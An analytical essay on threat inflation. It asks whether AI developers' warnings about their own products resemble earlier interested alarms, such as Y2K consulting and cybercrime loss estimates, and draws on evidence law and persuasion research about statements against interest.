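# Selling protection against outside threats and warning about one's own product

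## What makes a seller's warning suspect

People who profit from a danger have a reason to exaggerate it. Arms makers profit when governments fear an enemy, and computer consultants profited in the late 1990s when companies feared that their systems would fail at the start of 2000 (the Y2K problem). Political scientists call exaggerating a danger "threat inflation" and have studied it mostly in foreign policy. Developers of artificial intelligence are an unusual case because they warn that their own product could do enormous harm, in the worst case by killing everyone, while they continue to build and sell it. Critics group these warnings with earlier alarms raised by people who profited from them. Defenders reply that no arms maker has ever warned the public about its own weapons.

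The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) and stayed at the company, publicly agreed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from the same week, reported that he put the odds of AI killing humanity within ten years above 10 percent.

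Critics still saw such warnings as a sales pitch. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour called them "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' claims about its power. Marx (2026) wrote in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. In April 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused its rival Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected companies because it is good at finding security flaws. He acknowledged that some of the safety concerns are real, in remarks quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

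### Threat inflation and interested warnings

A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer give the standard definition of threat inflation in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a volume of studies on how leaders sell wars such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They define it as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They concede that many scholars, including several of their contributors, find the definition imperfect. One problem is the word "attempt", which can suggest that the speaker knows the true size of the danger and means to mislead.

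In a chapter on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Benjamin Friedman defines threat inflation without reference to intent. He describes it as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and says it "need not involve lying". He imagines someone who warns skiers on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches and tells them true stories of heliskiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The speaker leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire, so the listeners come away more frightened than they should be. Friedman thinks that American leaders mostly mislead on purpose, but under his definition an observer can identify threat inflation without first proving intent. This definition suits the AI case better because many critics of the AI companies do not accuse them of lying. As used here, threat inflation means creating concern about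 a danger beyond what a disinterested analysis would justify, with or without lies.

An interested warning is a warning from someone whose income or standing depends on whether people believe it. Sellers are the obvious source, but many other people give such warnings too. *High Anxiety*, a Cato Institute study, points out that officials who fear blame for a future disaster have a reason to warn loudly of unlikely ones. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says that employees who leave AI companies in protest can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but that these rewards do not invalidate what they say. An interested warning may be entirely accurate, as when a fire brigade warns that it needs a second engine and does need one.

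A warner's interest in alarm is the net effect on its profit when listeners come to believe that the danger is greater. This interest is positive for a company that sells missile defences, because customers buy more when they fear missiles more, and negative for a carmaker whose brakes are under suspicion. An AI company's warning may both excite an investor and persuade a legislator to propose a moratorium, so whether its interest is positive or negative depends on which effect is larger.

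A reference class is the set of past cases people use to judge a new one. For example, a doctor might estimate a patient's chances from what happened to earlier patients with the same disease. The estimate depends heavily on which earlier patients the doctor counts as similar. Judging a warning likewise depends on which earlier warnings are counted as similar.

### Sincerity, exaggeration and reality

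The debate about AI warnings treats three separate questions as one: whether the warner is sincere, whether the claim exceeds the evidence, and whether the danger is real. We can separate them by adding a shop that sells avalanche beacons to the bottom of Friedman's ski slope. The shopkeeper tells beginners that the slope above them will probably slide this week. He may believe this, or he may only want to sell beacons. The latest snow survey may support his "probably", or it may put the chance at one in a thousand. There may or may not be a weak layer beneath the surface. All eight combinations are possible, so the slope may be about to slide even if he is lying and has never read a survey, or be sound even if he is honestly repeating a careful one.

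Writers who treat the questions separately often reach mixed verdicts. The political scientist John Mueller wrote in Cato Unbound (2006) that terrorism was a "real" threat but that Americans had heard it very substantially exaggerated. On AI, Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but he considers the malevolent superintelligence they fear a fantasy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent sceptic about AI companies' claims, argued that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. He still found Coxon's account of the thinking inside two leading labs disconcerting and plausible, in a passage reproduced in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

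Coxon's denial that he was marketing therefore bears only on his sincerity, and sincere people can exaggerate a threat. *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*, an essay on the website of the oncologist Vinay Prasad, fully accepts that the warners believe what they say, but cites sincere medical predictions that failed, including Francis Collins's promise that by 2015 doctors would use genomics to choose a patient's blood-pressure pill. A warning can also work as advertising without anyone planning it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) observes that AI's risks can be real, as can the rewards of a stock-market flotation, and calls the warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not".

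In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that companies that believe their warnings must stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, while companies that do not believe them are cynically exploiting public anxiety. Both conclusions are about the companies' conduct, not about whether the systems are dangerous. Continuing to build also does not prove that the builders are insincere. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks it looks stupid to build something that one believes might wipe out one's species. But in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) suggests that a believer might build it anyway, thinking that somebody else will if they do not, and that if it does not kill its makers it may make them immortal. Those reasons may be bad, but people can sincerely hold them.

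### The inflation argument

These terms make it possible to state the critics' case explicitly. Few critics write it out in full, but most of what they say is part of it.

1. People who profit from alarm about a danger tend to exaggerate it.
2. AI developers profit from alarm about AI.
3. Their warnings therefore belong with the inflated threats of the past.
4. Listeners should therefore discount the warnings.

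There is a good deal of historical evidence for premise 1, some of it from the exaggerators themselves. *High Anxiety* recounts two cases. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state who oversaw the 1950 planning paper NSC 68, later explained that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into action on the Soviet threat, and that the case had to be "clearer than truth". John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union led in missiles. The United States was ahead, and Kennedy expanded the arsenal even after officials had told him this. Both men had political aims that frightening their audience would serve, though neither was selling anything. The study finds the same motive in arms companies and in security agencies defending their budgets.

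These cases cannot show how often people with something to gain exaggerate threats, because scholars of threat inflation collect the warnings that turned out to be exaggerated and leave out the ones that were right. The Cato study mentions Europe's early response to Hitler as a case in which governments underestimated a threat, with grave consequences. Premise 1 is safest as the claim that profiting from alarm pushes people toward stronger warnings, by an amount that varies from case to case.

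In support of premise 2, the critics point to several ways a company might profit from a frightening product. Serazio jokes that a machine that can end civilisation can surely deal with office email. The warning is therefore also a claim about the product's power, and investors as well as customers may take it that way. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, adds that alarm can bring regulation which rich companies can afford and new competitors cannot. The suspicion dates back to at least 2023, when researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* described it as something like "a reverse marketing campaign". In April 2026, The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* described a "paradoxical marketing strategy" that had worked brilliantly.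 These writers all identify possible gains, but premise 2 concerns the net gain, so the losses must be counted too.

### The objection from structure

An arms maker warns about someone else's weapon and offers its own as the answer, whereas an AI developer warns about its own product, which normally drives buyers away. Smith compares the AI companies to a door-to-door salesman for the "Cursed Microwave", which cooks perfectly, paralyses the whole family and carries a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would show the man out and call the FBI. He meant to mock the companies, not to defend their honesty, but the comparison also shows how strange their warnings would be as a sales pitch.

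Ordinary businesses behave as the objection predicts. According to an article in Fortune (2026), airlines stopped using the word "safe" in their publicity after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, because they had learned that a company strengthens a fear about itself by naming it. The same reasoning makes premise 2 doubtful for AI. *Big Technology* argues that the researchers' warnings invite pauses on data centres and could hurt OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares, when the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations. It concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57 percent of respondents said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and suggests that the executives' own talk of danger is partly to blame.

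This evidence weakens premise 2 without refuting it. The poll cannot separate the effect of executives' warnings from worries about jobs, cheating and electricity, and a message that repels voters may still attract investors. Marketing campaigns can also fail, so a bad result is little evidence of why anyone began one. The phrase "AI developers" adds a further complication because it covers companies, their executives, their staff and people who have just resigned. Coxon's warning may have raised his own standing while lowering the value of his former employer, in which case an argument about the company's profits would not apply to him.

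Some warnings have little to do with persuasion. Securities law requires companies to tell buyers of shares about material risks. By November 2026 Anthropic had a prospectus, the document in which a company offers its shares to investors. In *Anthropic’s prospectus*, Overton (2026) found that the document revealed the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight. A legally required warning is weak evidence that a company is either trying to frighten people or being unusually candid.

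The objection also applies to step 3. Even if AI developers do profit from alarm, they may differ so much from arms makers and security consultants that the record of those sellers is a poor guide to how AI developers behave. Critics can accept this difference and keep their conclusion. In December 1953, the heads of American cigarette companies met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, which became a model for industries that wanted to play down a hazard. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that AI companies do something "radically different" by flooding public debate with possible future risks. As his title indicates, he sees this as a new way for companies to protect themselves. Both sides can therefore agree that a maker's warning about its own product differs from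 an arms seller's warning, but disagree about whether the difference makes threat inflation less likely or only changes how it would work.

### What a motive can and cannot show

Even if the critics are right about every step, it does not follow that AI is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make this point in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book. Whether executives can raise money by talking about danger affects how far the public should trust them, but not how a machine would behave. Similarly, a manufacturer who would lose sales in a panic has a motive to call its product safe, and nobody takes that motive as proof that the product is dangerous.

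A motive can make a statement weaker evidence. If a shopkeeper would warn of avalanches every week, whatever the snow was like, skiers who hear his warning should believe what they did before he spoke, not conclude that the slope is safe. Step 4 is reasonable if "discount" means giving the warning less weight, but a fallacy if it means treating the warning as a reason for reassurance.

Listeners who disregard the seller's word need other evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares note that researchers with no corporate incentive, themselves included, gave warnings years before the present companies existed. This fairly answers the claim that the industry invented the danger to sell its products, but the two men also have an interest in being believed, because their standing depends on it. Their main advice is to ignore the executives and examine the technology.

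Outsiders can follow that advice only in part. The *Behind the Curtain* column points out that the large labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress nobody else can inspect. Friedman describes a similar position in national security, where information about threats comes mostly from the government or analysts tied to it, because few others can afford to watch foreign missiles. Disinterested analysts need evidence to expose an inflated threat, and in both fields the people giving the warning hold much of it.

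## Sellers of protection against outside dangers

A seller of protection sells a remedy against a danger it did not create (firms that also create the danger are a separate case). Makers of burglar alarms, antivirus software and missile defences all stand to gain when people fear the dangers they protect against. A household that puts its chance of a burglary this year at one in thousand will probably not pay for an alarm, while one that puts it at one in ten probably will. The seller can raise that estimate by talking to the household, which is cheaper than building a better alarm.

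### Why exaggeration goes unpunished

Sellers of every kind would like to exaggerate, but most have customers who find out. A restaurant that praises its bad food loses its diners after one meal. Protection is harder to judge because it is usually a credence good, meaning the buyer cannot tell, even after use, whether he needed it. Car repairs are another example. A driver who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car runs, but not whether the old gearbox would have lasted another five years. The mechanic may know, but he has a reason to recommend the new gearbox because he profits from selling it.

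If nothing bad happens after the purchase, the buyer can conclude either that the remedy worked or that he never needed it. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would certainly strike within the year. It buys a remedy that would stop the danger 95 times out of 100, and nothing bad happens that year. The probability of that outcome was 95 percent if the danger was real and 100 percent if it was not, so the company should now put the chance that the danger was real at 0.475 divided by 0.975, or about 49 percent, which is almost the same as before. Without the remedy, a year with no harm would have shown that the danger was not real. Buyers of a more effective remedy therefore learn less from their own experience and depend more on evidence from people who went without it.

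In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur tells a parable about a German town that heard, just before the year 1000, that the new century would bring rats to its public buildings. The town hired rat preventers at great expense, and no rats appeared. The town's embarrassed leaders then summoned the preventers to complain about the cost. Their complaint proves nothing, since the town hall would have had no rats whether the preventers were competent or fraudulent.

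A seller therefore risks little by overstating a danger but can lose a great deal by understating it, because a client who is wrongly told not to worry and is then injured can sue the consultant. For the same reason, an honest consultant who is unsure will lean towards the stronger warning.

People in the computer trade call selling by scaring customers "fear, uncertainty and doubt", or FUD. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, describes an example in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a paper he wrote with Barton and other colleagues. When he worked for a bank in the 1980s, security salesmen told him that banks were paying off extortionists. He truthfully denied it, and they answered that they knew it happened but he was not allowed to tell anyone. They kept this up until someone escorted them out. A customer cannot disprove such a claim, because the salesman treats the denial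 as part of the cover-up.

In defence, the buyer is a government spending other people's money. In his Cato Institute chapter, Friedman argues that small groups with a lot to gain from a policy will organise to promote it, while the many people who each lose a little will not. A weapons programme brings large benefits to a few firms and agencies, and everyone else pays through slightly higher taxes or more debt. The beneficiaries hire experts to explain the threat. Checking those experts would take taxpayers more effort than the possible savings justify, so they rationally stay ignorant. Friedman expects expensive and aggressive policies wherever benefits are concentrated and costs are diffuse. This pattern fits the bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s and the spending on terrorism after 2001. He expects more balanced debate where a policy also places a heavy burden on some people, as when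 young Americans who faced the draft informed themselves about Vietnam. Rival interests can also expose an exaggeration, as when the air force corrects an army estimate that threatens the air force's budget. But agencies tend to outlive the threats that created them, and Friedman thinks they may issue stronger warnings as a threat fades, because their funding is then at risk.

### The Y2K repairs

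Y2K is a better test than most alarms because the danger had a fixed date and many people reached it without buying much of the remedy. The fault was real. Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the US Senate's Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained that programmers expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines and software. Many owners kept the old programs. In 1999, such a program could calculate the age of a woman born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99 to get 34. In 2000, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Other programs would read 00 as 1900 and reject a valid licence as a century out of date.

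The repair was simple in principle. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, programmers had to find every two-digit date and expand it to four digits by putting 19 or 20 in front. This was a huge job because the dates sat in obscure places in many kinds of programs. Some programmers used a shortcut called windowing, which kept the two digits and treated numbers below a chosen "pivot year" as belonging to the 2000s. Neither method helped much with embedded chips, the microchips built into medical devices, factory controls and other equipment. According to the article, there were something like 50 billion of these chips worldwide, and it was nearly impossible to find out how many would misread the date.

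Companies and governments hired contractors to list, test and rewrite their systems, and scrapped equipment they could not repair. Some of the firms advising them also forecast the failures. The economist John Quiggin, the best-known academic critic of the effort, describes the research firm Gartner Group as Y2K consultants. Gartner's estimates of when failures would occur circulated widely. In a blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (2009), Quiggin complained that governments and companies based their big decisions on anecdotes and on reports from consultants "with an obvious axe to grind".

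Nobody knows what the work cost, because organisations never agreed on how to count it. Many assumed a dollar for each line of code. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gathered several estimates. The US Commerce Department put spending by American government and business at about $100 billion, including a little over $8 billion by the federal government. Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion for the United States. International Data Corporation, another research firm, estimated $134 billion for the United States and $320 billion for the world, and a Newsweek journalist estimated $500 billion for the world. The Commerce Department pointed out that some of this spending was on new computers that companies would have bought later anyway.

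### What failed, and where

Hundreds of computer failures occurred on and around 1 January 2000, most of them small. The committee's list includes 800 slot machines in Delaware that shut down, $50 million in Medicare payments that arrived a day late and English birth certificates dated 1900. The cash registers in Godiva Chocolates' New York shop were down for up to three hours. More worrying entries include an American satellite intelligence system that failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time, trouble with dialysis equipment in Swedish hospitals, and a fault at a Ukrainian nuclear plant that reduced power generation by 45 percent. The committee could not verify every incident or be sure that the date had caused each one, but it found no serious disruption anywhere.

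A calm New Year in the United States could mean that the repairs had worked, as in Arthur's town, so countries that had done less are more informative. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) concentrates on Italy, which observers generally considered the least prepared of the developed countries. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. In much of Eastern Europe and the developing world, people ignored the problem almost entirely. In November 1999 a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year, and the American and Australian governments planned to evacuate all but essential embassy staff from some countries. By the time midnight approached New York, Europe's computers were clearly still working.

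The committee had expected otherwise. According to a summary of its 1999 report by Internet Scout, a guide to online resources, it predicted only "a bump in the road" for Americans. It expected the most serious effects abroad and worried particularly about Russian nuclear power stations and missiles. Its domestic forecast was nearly right, but its foreign forecast was wrong about the countries where the remedy was least common.

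American small businesses provide similar evidence. Surveys had suggested that many of the more than 23 million were not ready, yet few reported trouble. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the federal effort, suggested that owners had fixed their problems quickly and not mentioned them. Quiggin observes that the council was in effect endorsing the cheap alternative he favours, "fix on failure", which is to wait until a program fails and then repair it.

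### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, defended the effort. After talking to many experts, he said that the world as people knew it would have ended without the work done after early 1998. The Senate committee also judged the spending necessary, arguing that the United States owned a quarter of the world's computers and that its systems were more complex and interconnected than most countries'. It admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Foreign governments had done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and they could use tools and experience that the Americans had already paid for. Multinational companies had repaired their own foreign plants and pressed their host countries to do the same. Many organisations had set their clocks back or switched to manual operation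 on the night.

Secrecy may also have hidden some failures. The committee found 32 countries that had reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had reported many in countries such as Australia, Germany and Britain. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that people abroad were too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Embarrassment could reasonably explain missing reports of small faults, but it could not hide a blackout, and the forecasts that justified embassy evacuations were about failures on that scale.

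Quiggin answers most of the committee's other points. He argues that Italy, unlike a poor country with few computers, had computers everywhere and so was exposed to the fault. Less advanced users should also have suffered more, because they relied on older programs. If late starters could copy American solutions in a few weeks, Australia could have saved money by doing the same. He adds that the date fault should already have caused failures in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had failed in 1999, so he concludes that the best forecast for critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

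Italy is weaker evidence than Quiggin's critique sometimes suggests, because the Italians did repair critical systems. Their experience shows that a limited programme was enough, but not what would have happened with no programme, which was Koskinen's subject. Quiggin would have done much as Italy did, repairing the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and leaving the rest until they failed. His disagreement with the committee is therefore about how much of the spending was useful. He grants that the work prevented some minor problems and brought side benefits, but thinks most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

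The clearest overestimate was of how many embedded chips would fail. According to the Senate committee, projections in late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate at 2 to 3 percent, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 found a rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower. For 50 billion chips, the projected rate means at least a billion failures and the tested rate means 500,000. The early projections were not necessarily threat inflation, since a disinterested engineer might have made the same bad guess before anyone had run the tests, but predictions of collapse made late in 1999 are harder to excuse.

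Y2K was partly a case of threat inflation. The warnings about old financial and payroll programs were sound, and the official forecast for the United States was fairly sober. Advocates then extended a plausible claim about mainframes to lifts, vending machines and whole economies, and by mid-1999 there was enough evidence to doubt these broader claims. How much the sellers contributed is less certain. In a January 2000 column, *Rankin On Thursday*, the New Zealand writer Keith Rankin noted that some people already thought "computer consultants on the make" had invented the whole scare, but he argued that the benefits had exceeded the costs. Quiggin, who thinks most of the money was wasted, also rejects the conspiracy theory. He thinks the consultants amplified and took advantage of an existing concern but did little lobbying for it.

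Quiggin puts more of the blame on the buyers' incentives. A manager who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would have gained little if he was right and risked his job if he was wrong, while one who ordered a complete overhaul was safe either way because he could credit a quiet New Year to it. The threat of lawsuits strengthened these incentives, since jurors could easily understand the fault and a company that had knowingly left it in place would almost certainly have lost in court. Quiggin thinks this helps explain why the panic was largely confined to English-speaking countries, which rely more on such lawsuits. If he is right, buyers would have overspent even if every consultant had been honest, although the consultants still profited from it.

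Governments made little effort to evaluate the Y2K repairs. Australia's report on an estimated A$12 billion of national spending was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits, and Quiggin found no serious evaluation anywhere. When he returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K*, he found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. The people who carried out the repairs still considered them a great success, while sceptics complained that nobody had checked whether they were.

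### How cybercrime figures grew

The sellers' role is easier to see in computer security, where firms have often measured the threats they warn about. Antivirus companies, consultancies, trade bodies and police forces all publish figures on online crime, and Anderson and colleagues counted more than 100 sources of data. The figures vary enormously. In March 2009 Edward Amoroso, the chief security officer of the telephone company AT&T, told a US Senate committee in written testimony that cybercrime revenues were about $1 trillion. An expert at Cisco put losses for the same year at $560 million. Revenues and losses are not quite the same thing, but that can hardly explain a factor of nearly 1,800. Cisco also sells security products, so firms with an interest in raising alarm do not always give the higher estimate.

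Most such totals come from surveys, and Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* how a handful of answers can dominate one. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost and use the answers to estimate losses in a population of 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so the researchers multiply every dollar he reports by 200,000:

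$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total, and a claim of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion. Nobody checks whether these claims are true.

Errors in a survey of losses push the reported total upwards. A respondent who forgets a $200 theft can lower the total by only $200, because nobody can report a loss below zero, but one who invents or inflates a loss can raise it without limit. In an opinion poll, by contrast, a few false answers do little harm, because each person has one vote and mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

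This problem is worse when the crime is rare. If a crime affects 2 percent of people, a survey of 1,000 will include about 20 victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if losses are as unevenly distributed as American wealth, about half of the estimate will come from one of those 20. Losses in real surveys can be even more concentrated. In a 2007 Gartner survey of phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords, the median loss was $200 and the mean was $857, which implies that the top 1 percent of victims suffered about 59 percent of the losses. Victims may also be more eager than others to answer questions about crime. If they respond five times as often, the survey will overestimate the number of victims by a factor of about five.

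The US Federal Trade Commission, which sells no security products, had the same problem. Its estimate of the cost of identity theft fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. In 2006 its staff discarded two of about 5,000 survey responses, one of which claimed a loss of $999,999 from theft of intellectual property. Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion and brought the 2006 total to about $53 billion, close to the figures for the other two years. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a few unchecked answers could also explain the larger totals.

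So a security firm can produce a frightening number without inventing anything, by running an ordinary survey, leaving the largest answers as they are and publishing the result. Careful checking would usually reduce the figure, and the firm has little reason to pay for it. Florêncio and Herley's employer had interests of its own, since fear of malicious software can drive customers from Windows to more tightly controlled systems such as Apple's. But readers do not have to trust them to accept their argument, because anyone can repeat the multiplication.

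### The recount

In February 2011 Detica, a security company owned by the arms maker BAE, published a report, commissioned by the Cabinet Office, which estimated that cybercrime cost the United Kingdom £27 billion a year, about 1.8 percent of national income. Many experts and journalists disbelieved the figure, and the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked academics what the evidence could support. Michael Levi, a criminologist who took part, wrote in ERCIM News that people had come to believe they needed very high, attention-grabbing figures to get money and powers to fight cybercrime.

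Detica attributed £21 billion of the total to losses by companies, mainly through espionage and stolen business secrets. Anderson and colleagues found "no obvious foundation" for the largest parts of this figure. Another £2.2 billion was for extortion, which Detica believed went largely unreported. Anderson recognised this as the claim the salesmen had made at his bank a quarter of a century earlier.

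For the recount, the researchers separated what criminals earn, what victims lose and what society spends on defence. They also separated old crimes that had moved online, such as tax fraud, from new ones that depend on the internet. Tax and welfare fraud cost each citizen a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars a year, and payment card fraud a few tens. Criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen from the new online frauds, but defending against those frauds and cleaning up after them cost at least ten times as much. The operators of one botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned about $2.7 million from it. The world probably spent more than $1 billion that year keeping spam out.

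The researchers admit that these figures have weaknesses. Their estimate of British losses to advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a small sum hoping to receive a fortune, is a guess with "no real evidence to support it". They refused to add up their table in case people quoted the total without its caveats. They also left out industrial espionage and extortion because they found no reliable evidence about either. Detica's £21 billion was therefore unsupported, but the researchers could not show that the true figure was small.

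Exaggeration also affected which remedies people bought. Security companies and others persistently over-reported the number of phishing websites and attackers. Some police forces concluded that the problem was too large and scattered to tackle, although a small number of gangs were responsible for many of the incidents. The United Kingdom was spending about $170 million a year on antivirus software and $15 million on policing cybercrime. The researchers recommended spending less on the antivirus products and firewalls that security companies sell and more on catching criminals.

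Banks, by contrast, have an interest in understating the same danger, because they want customers to trust online payments. British banks' reported losses from card fraud fell after 2008, but the researchers suspected that part of the fall came from banks pushing losses on to shops and cardholders.

The people who warned about computer crime were nevertheless right about much of it. When the Senate committee finished its work on Y2K in February 2000, it predicted that protecting vital systems from hackers, thieves and hostile states would be the next major challenge. Ten years later, about 1.1 million British broadband subscribers had a machine in a botnet at some point during the year, and criminals in the United States used stolen identities to claim $5.2 billion in tax refunds. The extortion that the salesmen had described to Anderson also eventually happened. In 2004 a gang threatened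 to knock online casinos off the internet and collected $4 million before the police arrested its members.

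## Why a maker's warning about its own product looks different

The security salesmen who told Ross Anderson that banks were paying off extortionists stood to make money if he believed them. If the chairman of a bank had told the press that his own bank was paying, he would have frightened his depositors and shown other gangs that the bank would pay. Anderson would have had good reason to take the chairman more seriously than the salesmen, even though both would have been making the same claim without proof.

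A statement against interest is one that would harm the speaker if people believed it, so listeners give it extra credit. Defenders of AI developers often put the developers' warnings in this category. They think a company that tells the public its product might cause a catastrophe resembles the bank chairman. Lawyers and psychologists studied such statements long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and their work suggests several conditions that the AI debate tends to leave out.

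### The rule in American courts

American courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement from outside the courtroom that one side offers as proof of what the speaker claimed, because the other side has no chance to cross-examine the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for statements against the speaker's own interest. *Facially Exculpatory Yet Inherently Incriminating* (2019), an article from Georgetown's law school, describes a defendant named Peteet, whose lawyers had an affidavit in which a man named Rogers made a powerful admission. Prosecutors asked the judge to keep the affidavit from the jury, and the jury never saw it. The prosecutors expected Rogers to invoke his right against self-incrimination if the defence called him, so Peteet's lawyers could use the affidavit only if it met three conditions. Rogers had to be unavailable as a witness.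 His statement had to be so damaging to him that a reasonable person in his position would have made it only if he believed it. Because the statement exposed him to prosecution, other circumstances also had to indicate clearly that it was trustworthy.

The exception also covers statements that threaten the speaker's money or property, expose him to a lawsuit or weaken his claim against someone else. A New Jersey Courts report on the state's version of the rule quotes the federal committee's reasoning that people do not make statements that damage themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true". The federal rule's wording is more cautious, because it refers only to what the speaker believed. A speaker's willingness to make a damaging statement is evidence that he is sincere, but it is evidence that he is right only if he was in a position to know.

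In 1994 the Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Williamson v. United States*. Officers had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted transporting it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson. The admission hurt Harris, but naming Williamson did not, and may have helped him, since a courier can hope for a lighter sentence than an owner. The court ruled that judges may admit only the parts of such a confession that damage the speaker. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that even people "who are not especially honest" seldom incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. But she observed that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie, particularly when the true part makes the speaker look bad.

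Listeners can judge each claim in a company's warning separately. An AI company that says its product could help someone build a weapon may be damaging itself. If it adds that only careful companies should therefore build such products, and that it is a careful company, those claims deserve no extra trust for following an admission.

The committee that drafted the federal rule also considered the audience. It noted that a suspect in custody who confesses and implicates someone else may be trying to please the police, whereas the same words to an acquaintance could easily count as a statement against interest. Similarly, a company's remark about danger may hurt it with customers but not with investors.

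### Speakers who surprise their listeners

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether ordinary people reason as the law assumes. Participants read a newspaper interview in which an invented criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, argued for either stricter, more powerful courts or more lenient ones. Other participants read the same arguments from a respected public official. When the criminal argued for leniency, readers' opinions moved slightly in the opposite direction. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites the experiment as evidence that people trust a speaker more when he argues against his self-interest.

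A later experiment separated two reasons for distrusting a speaker. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the study, which Wood ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers described the dispute so that participants began with neutral opinions. Participants then read part of a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the environmental side.

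The researchers varied what participants knew about the lawyer and his audience. Some learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. His audience was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. Participants expected a lawyer with an environmental past to take the environmental side, and they expected a lawyer speaking to environmentalists to tell them what they wanted to hear. Lawyers who did so were less persuasive than a lawyer who took a position participants didn't expect.

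Participants distrusted these predictable speakers for different reasons. They thought the lawyer who agreed with his audience was insincere, and that the lawyer with the environmental past was sincere but had a view of the facts distorted by his background. Wood calls the first problem a reporting bias and the second a knowledge bias. Listeners have less reason to think the facts explain a speaker's position when his background or audience already does, but if his position goes against both, the facts become the most plausible explanation.

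The distinction matters for AI because a financial loss answers only one of the two suspicions. Suppose an engineer joined an AI company because he already believed machines would soon outthink people. If his warning lowers the value of his own shares, listeners have good reason to think he means it. They may still think he would have reached the same conclusion whatever the company's tests had shown, just as the lawyer with the environmental past might have favoured the river whatever the state of the water.

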